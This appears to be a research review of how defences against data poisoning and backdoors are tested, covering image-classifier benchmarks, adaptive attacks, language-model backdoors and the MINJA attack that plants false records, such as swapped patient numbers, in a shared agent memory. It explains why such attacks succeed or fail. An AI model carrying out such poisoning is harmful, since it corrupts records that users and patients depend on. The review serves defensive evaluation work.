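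| Attack | Original test, recreated | Transfer, attacker knows the network | Transfer, attacker does not | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Not included | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | Not included | Not included | Not included | 26% |

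Poison makes up 1% of the data in every column of the benchmark, yet the Bullseye Polytope attack's success rate ranges from 2.3% to 85%. The columns differ in more than dataset size, so Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size alone, keeping the poison at 1%. They found no consistent trend across attacks. The curves for Feature Collision and Convex Polytope crossed, so which of the two looked stronger depended on the size of the dataset.

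These results make many older tests of defences hard to interpret. If researchers compare a defended model with an undefended one trained without random flips and crops, part of the apparent benefit may come from flipping and cropping, which most developers do anyway.

The results still show that poisoning can do harm. On a second dataset, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials against networks trained from scratch, and Witches' Brew in 32%. Each attack had only 25 trials, so the difference between them could be due to chance. In the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), who include several of the same researchers, report that Witches' Brew and another attack, MetaPoison, also worked against Google's commercial service for training image classifiers.

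The survey also has an example of the opposite outcome. Fawkes is a tool that alters people's photographs so that facial recognition systems trained on them fail to recognise the person. It worked against classifiers trained on small datasets, but other researchers later found it ineffective against real systems. In this case people were poisoning the data to protect themselves, and those who trusted the first test would have overestimated how safe their photographs were.

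### Attacking a defence on purpose

In most of the benchmark's attacks, the attacker trains a substitute for the victim's model, works out which small changes to the training pictures would mislead the substitute, and hopes the same changes will mislead the real model. If the victim trains the real model differently, the changes may not work.

This creates a trap for anyone testing a new defence, as Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, explain. Their defence applies adversarial training to poisoning. For each batch of training pictures, the software does the following:

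1. It splits the batch at random into practice poison and practice targets. In most tests, about three quarters of the pictures became practice poison.
2. It runs a known attack, which alters the practice poison so as to make the model misclassify the targets.
3. It trains the model to give every picture in the batch its correct label, including the altered ones.

The aim is to find the parameters θ that minimise the average of

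ℓ(θ; x_p + Δ_p, y_p) + ℓ(θ; x_t + Δ_t, y_t)

where ℓ is the loss, x_p a practice poison picture, x_t a practice target, and y_p and y_t their correct labels. The simulated attacker chooses the alterations Δ_p and Δ_t. For an attack without a trigger, Δ_t is zero.

The defence was extremely effective against an attacker who had prepared the attack on a model trained without it. Geiping and colleagues warn that this result means little, because most changes to training, even a different learning rate, would have a similar effect. A worthless defence could pass the same test if the attacker didn't know about it.

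The researchers let the attacker train the substitute model with the same defence and settings, so that its training again matched the real training. They also tried simulating the defence while the attacker was designing the poison, but this weakened the attack. An attacker can know the defence without knowing how best to exploit it, so a serious test has to try several approaches.

The defence still did well against the informed attackers. Witches' Brew succeeded in 90% of trials without the defence and in none with it, but the success rate of Convex Polytope fell only from 90% to 40%. Each figure came from about 20 trials, so the true success rate of Witches' Brew against the defence could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. In the Witches' Brew test, the defence also reduced ordinary accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and increased the training time from 16 minutes to more than four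 hours.

The same experiments show how easily a ranking can reverse. Against Bullseye Polytope, with only the last layer retrained, activation clustering and spectral signatures both cut the attack's success from 100% to zero with hardly any loss of accuracy. The researchers had told the filters exactly how many pictures were poisoned, which a real defender would not know. Against two backdoors with a patch as the trigger, the same filters barely helped or made matters worse:

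| Defence | First patch | Second patch | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% | 92% |
| Spectral signatures | 69% | 84% | 77% |
| Activation clustering | 80% | 87% | 80–81% |
| Adversarial training with patches from other pictures | 26% | 26% | 91% |

Somebody who saw only the Bullseye Polytope test would choose a filter, and somebody who saw only this one would choose adversarial training.

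### What was missing by 2022

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 100 papers, including about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences for image classifiers, and recorded which defences researchers had tested against which attacks. Researchers had tested about fifty defences against backdoors triggered by a patch, but only eleven against semantic triggers. Some of the most sophisticated attacks had been tested against one defence or none. Only about one defence in six had been tested against more than one kind of trigger.

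The survey found no coherent benchmark for defences. A fair one would be hard to build because defences have different requirements. Some need the whole training set, while others need data known to be clean, control over training, or access to the finished model's parameters. For example, a bank that receives a finished model can't use a defence that requires control over training, however well that defence scores.

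Adaptive attacks were scarce too. Cinà and colleagues list only four papers with attacks designed to break particular defences. In one, Koh and colleagues defeated the outlier filters. The other three were about backdoors and mostly broke the same few defences. All three defeated Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger-inversion method, and two defeated activation clustering. Nobody knew how most other defences would fare against an informed attacker.

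Some studies also gave the attacker unrealistic advantages. In some, the attacker controlled almost the entire training set. In others, researchers designed the poison for a particular test picture and measured success on the same picture. Success measured this way may not carry over to physical objects, because a camera in the street never takes exactly the same picture twice. Cinà and colleagues still consider such tests useful, since a defence that survives an unrealistically strong attacker should also survive a weaker one.

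### Tests on language models since 2025

Newer studies avoid some of these faults. Bullwinkel and colleagues included clean models in their tests of Microsoft's scanner, and Halloran and Bhatt checked that rewriting the training data had not made the models worse. Draganov and colleagues compared many defences, but against only one attack, so their results cannot show which defence is best in general.

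Several benchmarks cover agent memory. MPBench contains almost as many harmless examples as attacks, MemPoison measures accuracy when no poison is present, and MemSecBench checks whether an agent keeps its legitimate memories when it removes a false one.

Only some defences have been tested against attackers who adapt to them. MemShield and *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* included such attackers, and their detectors' recall fell in both cases. The tests of AM-Sentry and of Zhao and colleagues' harmless backdoor did not include them.

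A shared benchmark cannot fill this gap by itself. Its attacks were written in advance, so they are not tailored to the defence being tested, and a developer can adjust the defence until it handles them. Forethought's contest, in which the attackers try again after each improvement to the defence, would be a stronger test, but so far it is only a proposal.

Many of the tests also use far more poison than an outsider could plausibly supply. For most of the models that Microsoft scanned, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, whereas Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor by poisoning only a tiny fraction of the pretraining text. Heavy poisoning makes the test harder for methods that try to outweigh the poison, but may make it easier for scanners that look for memorised examples.

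### MINJA and its retest

Research on agent memory has begun to follow the same pattern as research on image attacks. Several of the defences above were tested against MINJA, an attack that requires no special access. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory several people share. By asking carefully worded questions, the attacker gets the agent to store a false record, for instance that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, MINJA's designers reported that more than 95% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and that on most datasets over 70% of attacks then led to the intended wrong answer.

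The 2026 retest used an agent that answers questions about electronic health records. The researchers tried 50 wordings of the attack, all with the same pair of patients and the same question about the length of an intensive care stay. They first gave the agent an empty memory, then one with six legitimate entries, two of which were about the targeted patient. They also varied how many stored entries the software retrieved for each question. The table shows the attack success rate.

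| Legitimate entries at the start | Attack messages | Entries retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 52.9% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.3% |

Six ordinary entries were enough to make the attack fail in most cases. The software retrieves the entries whose text is most similar to the question. A genuine entry about the patient contains only that patient's number, while the false ones contain a second number and so look less similar. With GPT-4o-mini, the injection success rate fell from 100% to 27%, which the researchers attribute to the software passing over the false entries. If they are right, the rate measures retrieval as well as storage. With Llama, the rate stayed close to 100%, but the model tended to follow the genuine entries.

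Retrieving more entries helped the attacker. If the agent stored all four attack messages, its memory held ten entries, so a retrieval limit of ten would have given the model the entire memory.

The researchers conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a hospital with millions of records, but they are extrapolating from only six. Records about other patients may not help much, because the agent's protection depends on how many genuine entries closely resemble the question, and a new patient may have none. The researchers also used the original attack without adapting it to a memory already in use. An attacker who knew how the software chose entries might adapt the attack and do better, much as Geiping and colleagues' attackers rehearsed on a defended model. Rates such as 52.9% and 6.7% are impossible with exactly 50 trials, so they must come from different numbers of trials.

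### How the retest's defences did

The same researchers built a defence with two layers. One checks each question and answer for suspicious wording and dangerous code. The other gives every candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1, stores it only if the score is high enough, and lowers the score as the memory ages. They tested the defence against 101 attack questions with two models.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
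|---|---|---|
| Candidate memories scored | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Stored | 0 | 82 |
| Poisoned memories among those stored | 0 | 54 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the defence kept out all the poison, but only because it stored nothing. With Gemini, two thirds of the memories it stored were poisoned. Every stored memory had a perfect score of 1.0, so checking the scores again at retrieval, with a threshold of 0.5, would have removed none of them.

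The researchers also found that the defence had accepted no memory with a low score and rejected none with a high one. But the defence had used those scores to make its decisions, so this doesn't show whether the scores were right. The scoring could also compare the agent's answers with the correct ones in the dataset, which a deployed agent would not have. The researchers recommend checking a claim such as a change of patient number against a reliable database before the agent stores it, so that the decision depends on the claim's source rather than its wording.

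### Four faults to check for

Readers need to know both the number and the percentage of poisoned documents to tell which kind of attack a defence has faced, because Souly and colleagues' backdoors depended on the number, while Phantom Transfer depended on the percentage. For agent memory, even both figures may not be enough. MINJA mostly failed in a test with two false entries among six genuine ones, a quarter of the memory, but it succeeded in 70% of cases on Tan and colleagues' question task when 20% of the memories were poisoned. A description of the attack should also give the number of entries retrieved and how closely they match the question.

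Testing a defence against many attacks is not enough if the people who designed them did not know about the defence. A paper should report what the attacker knew, how the researchers changed the attack in response to the defence, and whether they tried more than one approach. Testing against informed attackers is unnecessary for attacks within the budget that a certificate covers.

Tests of a defence need to measure lost utility, using legitimate material that the defence is likely to harm, such as genuine changes of address for a filter that rejects conflicting memories. The retest with GPT-4o-mini would have looked perfect if the researchers had reported only that no poison entered the memory.

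**The tests do not measure how long poisoning takes to discover or how much work is lost in repairing it.** The overview in Cinà and colleagues' survey marks only one defence as a forensic tool for working out afterwards which examples were poisoned. MemSecBench tests repair with no delay before it, although the length of that delay largely determines how much work a rollback destroys.

A reader can estimate that delay if a paper gives a detector's recall r and the operator runs the detector every T days. Poison that enters at a random moment waits T/2 days on average for the first check, and each miss adds another T, so the average delay is

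T × (1/r − 1/2)

With weekly checks, a recall of 90% gives an average delay of about 4 days, and a recall of 50% gives 10.5 days. For the agent that writes 40 memories a day, a rollback would then discard very roughly 170 or 420 entries. The formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the poison. But a detector that misses a false memory this week will probably miss it next week too, so the true average may be much longer, and some of the poison may never be found. Only a test that leaves the poison in place and keeps checking for weeks could measure the actual delay.
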